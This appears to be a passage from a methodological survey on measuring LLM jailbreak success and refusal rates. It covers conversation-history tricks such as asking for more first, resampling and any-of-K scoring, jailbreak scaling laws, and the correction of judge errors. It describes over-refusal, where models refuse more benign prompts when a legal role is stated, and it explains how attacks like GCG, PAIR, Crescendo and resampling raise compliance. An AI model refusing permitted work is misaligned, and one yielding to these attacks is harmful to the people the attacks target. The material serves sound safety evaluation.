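Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, but the larger request raised compliance to 65.8% for Opus and lowered it to 1.7% for Gemini. On 29 of the 60 items, Opus became more compliant and Gemini less, while both became more compliant on only two. The changes for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash were too small to distinguish from chance, but the changes for the other seven models were statistically significant.

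Opus 5 fully refused the larger request in 57.5% of these conversations, and in many of the others it supplied part or all of the ranking. It complied with the smaller request 42.3% of the time after a full refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise. The 65.8% figure therefore measures the effect of making the larger request first, regardless of how the model replied to it.

Adding items improved precision more than repeating each item did. For Opus 5, increasing the repeats from one to ten with all 60 items reduced the margin of error from 12.9 to 8.6 points. Increasing the items from ten to 60, with ten repeats each, reduced it from 19.4 to 8.7 points. The effect varied so much between items that extra responses to the same few items could not make up for a small sample of items.

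### Which conversation to compare with

In Jordan's warm-up condition, the model first answers a neutral factual question on the same topic. This lowered compliance for all nine models, by between 3.7 and 34.5 points, so the condition is not a good baseline for the door-in-the-face conversation. A tester might still prefer it to a direct request because the two conversations are of equal length, whereas a direct request has no earlier turn.

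Writing *D* for the direct rate, *W* for the rate after the warm-up and *B* for the rate after the larger request,

$$B-W=(B-D)-(W-D).$$

When compliance falls after the warm-up, *W* − *D* is negative, so subtracting it inflates the apparent effect of the larger request. Haiku 4.5's compliance after the larger request was 13.5 points higher than after the warm-up, but 16.0 points lower than when it was asked directly. Measured against the warm-up, all nine models would seem to become more compliant, which would be wrong for five of them. A tester can't correct this bias by subtracting a constant, because the same kind of warm-up left compliance unchanged or raised it slightly for requests from public benchmarks. The warm-up is still a useful control because it rules out the possibility that any earlier exchange would have produced the gain for Opus 5.

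The unrelated-refusal condition separates the effect of having refused something from the effect of scaling down that particular request. It opens with the larger request from an item on a different topic. With *U* for the rate after this opening,

$$B-D=(U-D)+(B-U).$$

In the run that included the unrelated-refusal control, the total effect for Opus 5 was +38.3 points, of which 16.8 came from the unrelated refusal and 21.5 from the link between the two requests. For Haiku 4.5 the total was −18.2 points, with −30.5 from the unrelated refusal and +12.3 from the link. The effect of the link was positive for all nine models, though clearly so for only seven. Models therefore differ mainly in how they respond to any earlier refusal, and a related larger request adds some compliance. Jordan notes that the experiment had no condition with a benign opening question on an unrelated topic, so it cannot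 separate the effect of a refusal from the effect of changing the subject.

### Refusals from public benchmarks

The gain did not carry over to requests from public benchmarks. Jordan tested six models on requests that each model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered when asked directly, for a total of 399 model-request pairs. No model became significantly more compliant after a larger request. Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points, but it was tested on only 30 requests, and the interval runs from a 33.3-point fall to a 6.7-point rise. This interval is too wide to show that the technique lowers Opus 5's compliance on these requests, but it rules out a gain close to the 36.5 points seen on the contentious verdicts.

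Jordan's explanation is that the verdict items ask only for an opinion, while most refused benchmark requests ask for something usable, such as instructions or code. When Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models answered 263 of the new versions every time. This shows that the type of output requested strongly affects refusal, but it doesn't show how output type alters the effect of a history, because the rewriting changed the final request. More direct but weaker evidence comes from the 39 benchmark requests for opinions or explanations that models sometimes refused. Making a larger request first raised compliance on these by an average of 6.4 points, which is compatible with no effect.

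### Context that raises refusal

Users often begin by stating their profession to explain why they are asking. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* that stating a profession can make small models less helpful. They sent 1,000 benign prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones to four open-weight models, with no prefix and with each of three prefixes. Two prefixes claimed a legal role (defence lawyer or counsel at a national supreme court), and the third was a known role-play jailbreak. The table shows refusal rates for the English prompts. Because the prompts are benign, a higher rate means a less helpful model.

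| Model | No prefix | Defence lawyer | Supreme court | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Both legal prefixes significantly raised refusals for Llama, Gemma and Apertus, while Qwen hardly changed. The effect varied by language. The supreme-court prefix raised Apertus's refusal rate from 1.4% to 25.1% in French but only from 1.9% to 3.5% in German. Kucherenko and colleagues also asked the models to extract information from real Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments, and the same prefix raised Llama's refusal rate on English text from 18.8% to 69.0%. Gemma, whose refusals had risen sharply on the benchmark prompts, refused almost none of the court texts with or without the prefix.

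These experiments show that adding the prefixes changed the refusal rate, but not that the claim of legal authority caused the change. When Kucherenko and colleagues paraphrased the legal prefixes for one category of prompts, refusals stayed well above the baseline. For Apertus, however, the paraphrased lawyer prefix led to 57 refusals in 200, compared with 34 for the original. The paraphrases matched the originals in length and style, so it is still possible that any formal introduction of that length would have some effect, which a neutral introduction would test.

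A jailbreak prefix can make a model more cautious. Kucherenko and colleagues found that Llama refused nearly four times as many benign prompts with such a prefix as without it. They did not test harmful requests, but if the prefix has a similar effect on those, adding it could lower the measured attack success rate.

### No fixed conversion from direct rates

Jordan's results show that testers can't estimate the rate in conversation by measuring only direct requests and multiplying by a factor. The factor for asking for more first would be 2.2 for Opus 5 and 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model would also need a different factor for each type of history, since GLM-5's compliance in 3R-Bench halved after one history and rose by almost a quarter after another. The factor would still depend on the request, since Opus 5 showed a gain on verdicts but not on benchmark refusals. Correcting for all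 of this would require measuring each combination of model, history and request, which would already give the tester the conversational rate.

Earlier text also affects how models rank. In Jordan's experiment, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 complied with direct requests at nearly the same rate (29.8% and 29.3%). After the larger request, Opus complied nearly five times as often as Haiku.

### Grouping conversations by the model's replies

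In the experiments so far, the researchers assigned each conversation its history or opening request, so the differences between conditions are causal effects of that choice. Many analyses instead group conversations by how the model replied earlier. Jordan cites a red-teaming study by Singhania and colleagues in which the attack success rate was 54.7% overall but only 6.6% in conversations that began with a refusal. This pattern can arise even when history has no effect, so it doesn't show that an early refusal protects the model for the rest of the conversation.

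Suppose a model answers half of a set of requests 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, whatever came before. If it refuses on the first turn, there is a 90% chance that the request is one of those it rarely answers. Its chance of complying on the next attempt is then

$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18.$$

After an initial compliance the chance is 82%. The gap of 64 points comes entirely from which requests end up in each group.

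In Jordan's data, Opus 5 complied 42.3% of the time after fully refusing the larger request, 13 points above its overall rate of 29.3% when asked directly. This comparison is distorted because the items whose larger version the model refuses are also items it seldom answers directly. When Jordan compared the same items, weighting each conversation equally, the gain was 27.0 points. Matching by item removes much of the distortion, but the model's first reply still determines which conversations are compared.

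*TAF-MED* uses this kind of grouping to calculate its collapse rate, the share of initially safe conversations that later turn unsafe. In each of its 500 medical scenarios, a user with a serious condition announces a plan to self-treat, asks for medication advice, and then asks two follow-up questions. The user's messages are fixed, and each model's own replies stay in the history.

Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a safe response, 1,789 (61.4%) later contained an unsafe one. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 96.2%. These figures are probably slightly low, because in a sample of 400 conversations, the rate was 60.1% when two physicians labelled the responses and 54.7% when the automated judge did.

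The collapse rate is a sound description of failures that a first-turn test would miss, but it does not show that the earlier turns caused them. The follow-ups are different questions from the opening one, and the study did not test models on them without the preceding exchange. The rate of unsafe second-turn responses also varied widely by type of follow-up. It was 79.9% when the user asked what other people take and 21.5% when the user asked about obtaining medicine from a pharmacy. The study did not assign these types at random, but the difference suggests that the wording of the follow-up strongly affects whether the response is unsafe.

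Comparing models is also difficult because each model has its own set of safe starts. Llama 4 Maverick began safely in only 219 scenarios and Grok 4.3 in 418, so their rates cover different mixtures of cases. For some pairs, the published totals show that this does not matter. Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro both began safely in at least 287 scenarios. Gemini stayed safe in only 14 of its safe starts, so it must have collapsed in at least 95% of the shared scenarios. Grok collapsed 102 times in total, so it collapsed in at most 36% of the shared scenarios.

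Other comparisons remain uncertain. DeepSeek v4 Pro gave fewer unsafe first responses than Llama 4 Maverick (24.8% against 55.0%) but had a slightly higher collapse rate (81.9% against 79.5%). They are one of four pairs of models, out of 28, whose order differs between the two measures. Llama's 219 safe first responses may have come in the scenarios where a safe response is easiest. *TAF-MED* suggests giving every model the same safe first response. Each model's collapse rate would then cover all 500 scenarios, but the first response in each history would no longer be the model's own.

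### Who wrote the history

A fabricated history gives every model identical text, which makes the models easier to compare, but a model may respond differently to replies it did not write. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as a choice between two kinds of game, so that they would not mistake an ordinary refusal for a sign that the model had recognized inserted text. They inserted replies that argued for the option a model normally rejects, then asked the model whether it had written them. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on how the researchers made them, and never denied writing its own text.

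Models could abandon the preference in an inserted reply without recognising that they hadn't written it. When the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 28% of cases while still attributing the reply to itself. Models were more likely to identify an insertion if its style was unusual, while an unusual preference made them more likely to abandon that preference. Most models almost never mentioned inserted replies unless asked, so a tester can't assume that a fabricated history worked just because the model didn't object. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues recommend measuring whether models recognise inserted text whenever an evaluation depends on it.

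The 3R-Bench results may not fully apply to real conversations. The benchmark's histories contain the same assistant reply twice, which is unusual, and Yang and colleagues did not test whether models noticed the repetition. Sonnet may have complied less after a fabricated acceptance because the history was implausible, and the drop might not occur if Sonnet had really accepted the earlier request.

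Histories the model wrote itself avoid this problem, but they differ from model to model and are partly a result of the behaviour under test. Researchers can still run a controlled experiment by editing a finished conversation. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed the recorded user messages, replaced the model's earlier replies with a neutral acknowledgement, and had the same model produce a new final response. On ordinary tasks such as coding and mathematics, this raised the average score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

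Two of their controls would be just as useful in safety tests. In one, they made the neutral replies as long as the originals, and the result hardly changed (0.068, against 0.069 for short replies on the same conversations), so the shorter history did not cause the gain. In the other, they replayed conversations without edits, because generating a new response can change the outcome by itself. Li and colleagues point out that the measured effect holds only for the recorded user messages, since a real user who received different replies might have asked something else.

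Some tests give a model a conversation history that another model produced. For *TurnFlow*, a benchmark of how well models keep track of a user's changing requirements, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) selected cases in which one model passed and another failed. Failing models passed 62.5% of the time when given the passing model's earlier dialogue, and passing models failed 60.4% of the time when given the failing model's. No verdict changed when a model reused its own earlier dialogue. Inheriting another model's dialogue therefore usually changed the result to match that model's, but the average effect over all cases would be smaller because Chen and colleagues chose cases where the models disagreed.

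Using conversations from another model caused less error in a test of closely related models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave after release. The new model writes only the next response in real conversations with an earlier model. For GPT-5.4, they compared forecasts based on conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecasts based on GPT-5.4's own conversations. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, using the older conversations changed the estimated rate by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Differences between the test environment and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently, caused larger errors. A factor of 2.5 is tolerable in a forecast of rare events, but it could easily reverse the ranking of two models with similar rates.

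## Repeated attempts and any-of-K scoring

In the paired experiments on conversation history, some requests switched between refusal and compliance only because the decoder samples at random. An attacker can exploit the same randomness by resending a refused request. The one-shot rate is the fraction of base requests that succeed on a single attempt, and the any-of-*K* rate is the fraction that succeed at least once in *K* attempts.

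Let *p_i* be the probability that one attempt at request *i* succeeds. If the attempts at a request are independent, all *K* of them fail with probability (1 − *p_i*)^*K*. Over *m* requests, the expected rates are

$$R_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i,\qquad R_K=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl[1-(1-p_i)^K\bigr].$$

The arithmetic is the same as for success in any of several turns, except that each attempt starts from a fresh context.

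The one-shot rate depends only on the average of the *p_i*, but the any-of-K rate also depends on how they vary between requests. For example, a model with a 5% chance of complying with every request has the same one-shot rate as a model that always complies with one request in twenty and never with the rest, but its any-of-K rate is higher when K is greater than 1.

| Score | 5% chance on every request | One request in twenty always succeeds |
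|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 5% | 5% |
| Any-of-10 | 40% | 5% |
| Any-of-50 | 92% | 5% |

For a given one-shot success rate *r*, the any-of-*K* rate is highest, at 1 − (1 − *r*)^*K*, when every request is equally difficult. It is lowest, at *r*, when every request either always succeeds or always fails. A one-shot rate of 5% is therefore compatible with an any-of-50 rate anywhere from 5% to 92%, and a tester who records one response per request can't narrow this range.

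With *n* responses to each request, the tester can estimate the any-of-K rate for any *K* up to *n*. If *c* of the *n* responses are harmful, the chance that a random selection of *K* of them includes at least one harmful response is

$$1-\binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}.$$

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, uses this calculation to obtain the whole curve from a single large sample.

### Resampling as an attack

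Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B compared a one-shot rate with an any-of-K rate. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which searches for an adversarial suffix, had a success rate of 0.31. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the decoder's settings, had a rate of 0.89. Huang and colleagues, who developed Generation Exploitation, concluded that it was more effective.

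In one comparison, researchers ran GCG for 500 optimisation steps per request and took one response to the final suffix. For their own attack, they took eight responses under each of 49 decoding configurations, or 392 per request. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and the judge labelled only that one. The resulting success rate is close to the share of requests for which at least one of the 392 responses succeeds, since Chouldechova and colleagues found that having the judge also select the response raised the rate only modestly. A request with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also score GCG on 392 attempts, using suffixes from different stages of its search.

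They then tested whether the decoding configurations made Llama 2 more vulnerable. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every configuration and calculated the one-shot and any-of-49 success rates. The one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, the chance of success fell for many requests, while others that had practically no chance gained a small one. The average hardly moved, but over 49 attempts, many of the requests with a small chance succeeded at least once.

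In a third test, they sent 160 bare requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. The any-of-50 rate was 0.83. Chu and colleagues earlier compared 17 jailbreaks using the same requests and about 50 attempts each. Their best jailbreak reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others stayed below 0.6. The published baseline of 0.31 came from one response per bare request, so it made the jailbreaks look much more useful than they were. The two studies used different judges, so their rates can't be compared exactly. Many of the 160 requests are also harmless enough that a sensible model would answer them, so 0.83 overstates how often resampling produced harm.

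*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. With one response to each of 50 bare requests, the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B was zero under all three judging methods. With 100 responses per request, it was 50% under a language-model judge and 100% under a search for refusal phrases. Some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, which helps explain the difference between the judges.

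Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the two scores still differ for current models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one did. In cybersecurity, influence operations and general harmful content, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could find a working attack in most scenarios. In biology and chemistry, the search found one in fewer than half.

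Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably remove the randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero. Repeated responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Predicting the rate for many attempts

Attackers can automate thousands of attempts, but testing each request that often is expensive. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SABER, a method that predicts the any-of-K rate from fewer attempts.

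Putting each request's observed success rate into the formula for *R_K* gives too low a prediction because it treats every request with no observed success as unbreakable. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 61% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts, but would almost certainly succeed within 1,000.

SABER assumes instead that the chances *p_i* follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging (1 − *p*)^*K* over this distribution gives the share of requests still unbroken after *K* attempts:

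$$1-R_K=\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+K)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+K)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}.$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers, and the approximation holds for large *K*. The method works as follows:

1. Make *n* attempts at each request and count the successes.
2. Find the α and β that make these counts most probable, allowing for chance in each count.
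3. Extrapolate from the measured any-of-*n* rate:

$$\hat R_K=1-(1-R_n)\left(\frac{n}{K}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

The parameter α describes how many requests have a near-zero chance of being broken on each attempt. When α is small, there are many such requests, and extra attempts break them slowly. With α = 0.16, making ten times as many attempts leaves 69% of the previously unbroken requests unbroken, compared with 10% when α = 0.99. Feng and colleagues' formula implies that a small α means slow growth, although they write in one passage that it means fast growth.

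They tested SABER on 159 requests with three attacks, two models and two judges. It predicted the any-of-1,000 rate from 100 attempts per request with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. SABER's largest error was 6.05 points. The table shows the fitted parameters for GPT-4.1 mini under one judge, the rates those parameters imply, and the measured rate after 1,000 attempts.

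| Attack | α | β | Implied one-shot | Implied any-of-1,000 | Measured any-of-1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM (a trained suffix generator) | 0.16 | 0.44 | 27% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 (a trained prompt rewriter) | 0.99 | 3.94 | 20% | 99.6% | 99.97% |
| Random text changes | 0.37 | 2.14 | 15% | 90.3% | 92.6% |

ADV-LLM has the highest success rate on a single attempt but the lowest after 1,000 attempts. Random text changes overtake it by the fifteenth attempt. A developer who chose an attack by its one-shot rate would therefore choose the wrong one for testing a model against a persistent attacker.

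SABER assumes that attempts at a request are independent and equally likely to succeed, so it does not cover attackers who learn from refusals or providers who block an account after several suspicious messages. The beta distribution is also only an approximation. It passed the tests of fit in nine of the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge but failed in three, where the predictions were still fairly accurate.

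The formula also implies that every request will eventually break. If a share π of requests can never succeed, the curve levels off below 100%:

$$R_K\approx(1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}K^{-\alpha}\right).$$

After 100 failed attempts, an evaluator can't distinguish an unbreakable request from one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on each attempt. Over 10,000 attempts, the second request would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Predictions from 100 attempts to 10,000 depend heavily on the assumed distribution of success chances, because the data contain almost no information about chances that small.

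Testing more requests can improve the estimate of α more than making further attempts at each one. In simulations by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. The fitted parameters still apply only to the kind of request, attack, model and judge that were tested.

Biroli disputes the fixed exponent in SABER's formula. In Biroli's model, the logarithm of the success chance is roughly normally distributed across requests, which implies fewer requests with extremely small chances than the beta distribution does. The share of requests still unbroken then falls faster and faster relative to a power law as attempts increase. Biroli fitted both distributions to results from Qwen2.5 3B and 7B with up to 100 random alterations per request, then predicted the results for up to 10,000. Predictions of the unbroken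 share from Biroli's model were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while those from the beta fit were off by about 1.7 for the 3B model and nearly 2 for the 7B.

This is good evidence against relying on SABER's exponent far beyond the measured range, at least for these models. For the 3B model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. The main attack in these experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker cannot do to a closed model. Biroli found a similar pattern with random changes to characters, but did not test models larger than 9B.

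### How injected text changes the curve

SABER's power law describes a set of requests that includes some with almost no chance of success. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that injecting adversarial text can remove these nearly safe requests and change how the unbroken share falls. They compared bare requests with requests carrying text generated by two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, on Llama and OLMo models. For large *K*, the two patterns are

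$$1-R_K\sim C K^{-\nu}\quad\text{(polynomial)},\qquad 1-R_K\sim C K^{-\nu}e^{-\mu K}\quad\text{(with exponential decay)}.$$

The constants *C* and ν may differ between the two cases. The polynomial pattern appeared without injection, and the exponential factor appeared when the injected text was strong enough relative to the model's safety training.

The explanation depends on the safest requests. Let *e*^(−μ) be the least upper bound on the probability of a safe response across all requests in the population. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, this bound is 1 and μ is zero. The unbroken share then falls slowly, because the requests that survive longest have ever smaller chances of being broken. If the injected text gives even the safest request some minimum chance of producing harm, μ is positive, and each further attempt breaks at least a fixed fraction of the remaining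 requests.

For example, with ν = 0.5, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts reduces the unbroken share by a factor of about 3.2. If every request also has at least a 1% chance of success per attempt, the extra 900 attempts reduce it by a further factor of about 8,500.

Tests on bare requests therefore cannot provide the curve for jailbroken ones, even if the tester knows the single-attempt success rate under jailbreak. Measuring a few jailbroken attempts may not be enough either. A minimum success chance of 0.1% per attempt reduces the share of unbroken requests by only about 10% over 100 attempts, and a tester could easily mistake this for a slightly different exponent. Over 10,000 attempts, it reduces the share by a factor of about 22,000. A power law fitted to the first 100 attempts would greatly overstate how many requests remain unbroken after 10,000.

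Injection does not always have this effect. Halder and colleagues found that a model they call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to the polynomial pattern under attack, while Llama 3.2 3B departed from it substantially. SABER's power law also gave good predictions of the results of several jailbreaks at up to 1,000 attempts.

Biroli offers a different explanation for the exponential pattern. Any finite set of requests has a hardest one. Once the others have almost certainly broken, the unbroken share is approximately

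$$\frac{(1-p_{\min})^K}{m},$$

where *p*_min is the success chance of the hardest request. This is exponential even if the wider population contains much harder requests. When Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets of the requests, the exponential pattern began later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

Biroli's experiments used random alterations, however, and the model does not cover attacks such as GCG, which optimise the text by building on earlier attempts. The experiments therefore don't show that the size of the request set caused the change Halder and colleagues observed. Repeating the injected test with more requests would help decide between the explanations. If the text gives every request a minimum chance of success, adding requests should not keep delaying the exponential pattern.

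### Requiring repeated success

Any-of-K scoring counts a request as broken after one success, however unreliable the attack. Monteuuis and colleagues propose the opposite rule, which counts an attack as successful only if all *k* trials succeed. For independent trials, the rate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p_i^k.$$

Requiring the attack to succeed on both of two attempts reverses the order of the two example models. The model with a 5% chance on every request falls to 0.25%, while the model that always complies with one request in twenty stays at 5%. The first model is more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying, and the second to an attacker who needs the same attack to keep working.

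Monteuuis and colleagues applied the rule to repeated verdicts from the judge, in a procedure called CAS-eval. They tested four attacks on five open-weight models and reported that requiring more than one success lowered the attack success rate by up to 30 percentage points. In their detailed results, moving from one verdict to ten lowered the rate by 12 to 24 points. For PAIR, an attack that uses a second model to revise its prompts, it fell from 96% to 80%.

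These declines came entirely from randomness in the judge, so they do not show that the attacks stopped working when repeated. When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, the rate was the same for one verdict and ten. For Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, the ten-verdict rate was 86% at temperature zero and 32% at 1.0. The researchers attribute part of the variation between runs to the small evaluation set. It had only ten prompts, so one changed result moved the rate by ten points.

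They describe the single-verdict rate as inflated, but requiring ten harmful verdicts can make the rate too low. If a judge labels a harmful response correctly 95% of the time, and its verdicts are independent, that response will pass all ten checks only about 60% of the time. Repeating the verdict shows how many responses are borderline for the judge, but a majority vote would reduce random errors with less bias.

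A companion procedure, CAS-gen, comes closer to testing whether the attack itself is reliable. It sends a candidate jailbreak to the model *k* times and keeps it only if the judge labels every response harmful. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 added 12 to 30 percentage points to the share of jailbreaks that later passed ten verdicts. An attacker who needs a dependable jailbreak can therefore select for one, but the search takes longer.

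### Matching the attempts to the threat

The one-shot rate suits a threat in which each person makes one attempt, or in which the provider blocks an account after a failure. The any-of-K rate suits an attacker who can retry easily and recognise a successful response. An attacker who receives 99 useless answers and one accurate one may not know which to trust, especially on a technical subject. The all-of-K rate suits someone who wants to build a service around a jailbreak or share it with others, and so needs it to work every time.

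The probabilistic threat model should include the attempt budget among its conditions, and attacks should be compared under the same budget. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna 7B. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% of requests, against 32% for DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fictional scenario. But the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception had one. When the researchers limited each attack to five responses, DeepInception led by 50 percentage points. They also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the reversal can't be attributed to the response limit alone.

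Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving attacks equal response budgets, but caution that this does not equalise the computation they use. GCG may need hundreds of optimisation steps to produce a suffix and then take only one response, while PAIR makes extra calls to the model that revises its prompts.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, a model that never produces harm will still have an any-of-100 success rate of about 63%. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including how it selects among responses, because a judge that is accurate enough to score one response may be too error-prone for any-of-100 scoring.

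Testers also need to specify what changes between attempts. Sampling ten responses to one altered prompt is different from altering the prompt ten times, because some alterations work much better than others. With *N* alterations and *M* responses to each, Biroli writes the chance of breaking a request as

$$1-\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_a\bigl[(1-p_a)^M\bigr]\Bigr)^N,$$

where *p_a* is the chance of success with alteration *a*. For the same total number of responses, using a new alteration every time does at least as well on average, since repeated responses to a poor alteration are mostly wasted. If new alterations cost more than responses, however, an attacker may do better by sampling each one several times.

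A similar problem arises when researchers try several versions of an attack and report only the best. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for also reporting the share of requests on which at least one version succeeded. If three versions each succeed on 30% of requests, together they could succeed on 30% to 90%, depending on how much their successes overlap. The best single rate describes an attacker who must choose one version, so it can understate the success of an attacker who can try all three.

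Reporting the rate at several values of *K* lets readers choose the one that fits their own threat. Feng and colleagues also suggest reporting the number of attempts needed to reach a chosen rate. For random text changes on Llama 3.1 8B, breaking 95% of requests took 484 attempts per request, and SABER predicted 466 from the first 200 attempts. This number does not exist if the chosen rate is unreachable, as 95% would be for a model on which more than 5% of the requests cannot be broken.

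## Judging the responses that jailbreaks produce

A jailbreak prefix can raise the measured attack success rate without making the model's output more harmful, because it can change how often the judge is wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues collect several examples. Some jailbreaks lead models to invent content that commonly used judges mistake for a successful attack, and prefixes made of unnatural text may make this more likely. One judge flagged responses that contained only an end-of-text marker. Judge errors also vary by model. Two judges often labelled Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe response as harmful.

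Two rates describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. Let *a* be the true rate, the fraction of responses that meet the success criterion. The judge flags a response either because it is harmful and the judge detects it, or because it is harmless and the judge makes a mistake. On average, the measured attack success rate is therefore

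$$\mathrm{ASR}=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot a+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a).$$

Suppose 5% of a model's responses are harmful and the judge detects 90% of them. With a false positive rate of 2%, the measured attack success rate is 4.5% + 1.9% = 6.4%. If a prefix makes the harmless responses more confusing and the false positive rate rises to 10%, the measured rate more than doubles to 4.5% + 9.5% = 14%, although still only 5% of the responses are harmful.

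A prefix can also disguise harmful responses. If the judge then detects only 60% of them and the false positive rate stays at 2%, the measured rate falls to 4.9%.

### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for *a* gives

$$a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges and estimates the two error rates from a sample of responses that people have also labelled, called a calibration set. In the example, the correction gives (14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 5%, which is the true rate.

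The correction is unstable when TPR − FPR is small, because any error in the numerator is divided by a small number. At a true rate of 5%, overestimating the false positive rate by one percentage point lowers the corrected rate by about 1.2 points if TPR − FPR is 0.8, and by about 5 points if it is 0.2. If TPR and FPR are equal, the verdicts carry no information about harm and the formula divides by zero.

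Even with a good judge, the corrected rate can have a wide margin of error when harm is rare. Suppose the tester estimates the judge's 10% false positive rate from 200 harmless responses. That estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points, which becomes 2.5 points in the corrected rate. The 95% interval for the corrected rate then runs from about 0% to 10%, even if the tester knows the true positive rate exactly and has unlimited verdicts from the judge.

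The calibration set must also resemble the responses under test. If the tester uses the 2% false positive rate from bare requests to correct the 14% success rate measured under the prefix, the result is 13.6%, almost as far from the true 5% as the uncorrected figure. Using the false positive rate from prefixed requests to correct the 6.4% measured on bare requests gives −4.5%, which is impossible.

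*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can badly distort the comparison between them. The experiment used exam questions, not jailbreaks. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3 points. The judge was much worse at telling Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones (TPR − FPR was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen), so the shared correction magnified the bias. Correcting each model with its own error rates avoided the false certainty, but the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

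Another method, PPI++, starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge's verdicts only to adjust it, giving them less weight when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 14.9 points was too large, and the true value fell just below its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points. No correction makes up for the missing human labels when the judge is this poor.

### Judges that reorder the models

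A judge can have the same overall accuracy on two systems but different error rates on each. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful responses half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the judge flags 90% of the first system's harmful responses (the true positive rate) and 30% of its harmless ones (the false positive rate), compared with 76% and 16% for the second.

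TPR − FPR is 0.6 for both systems, so comparing it across models would not reveal the problem either. Fiedler recommends the comparison as a warning signal but cautions that matching values are not enough to justify a shared correction. Testers need to compare the two error rates separately.

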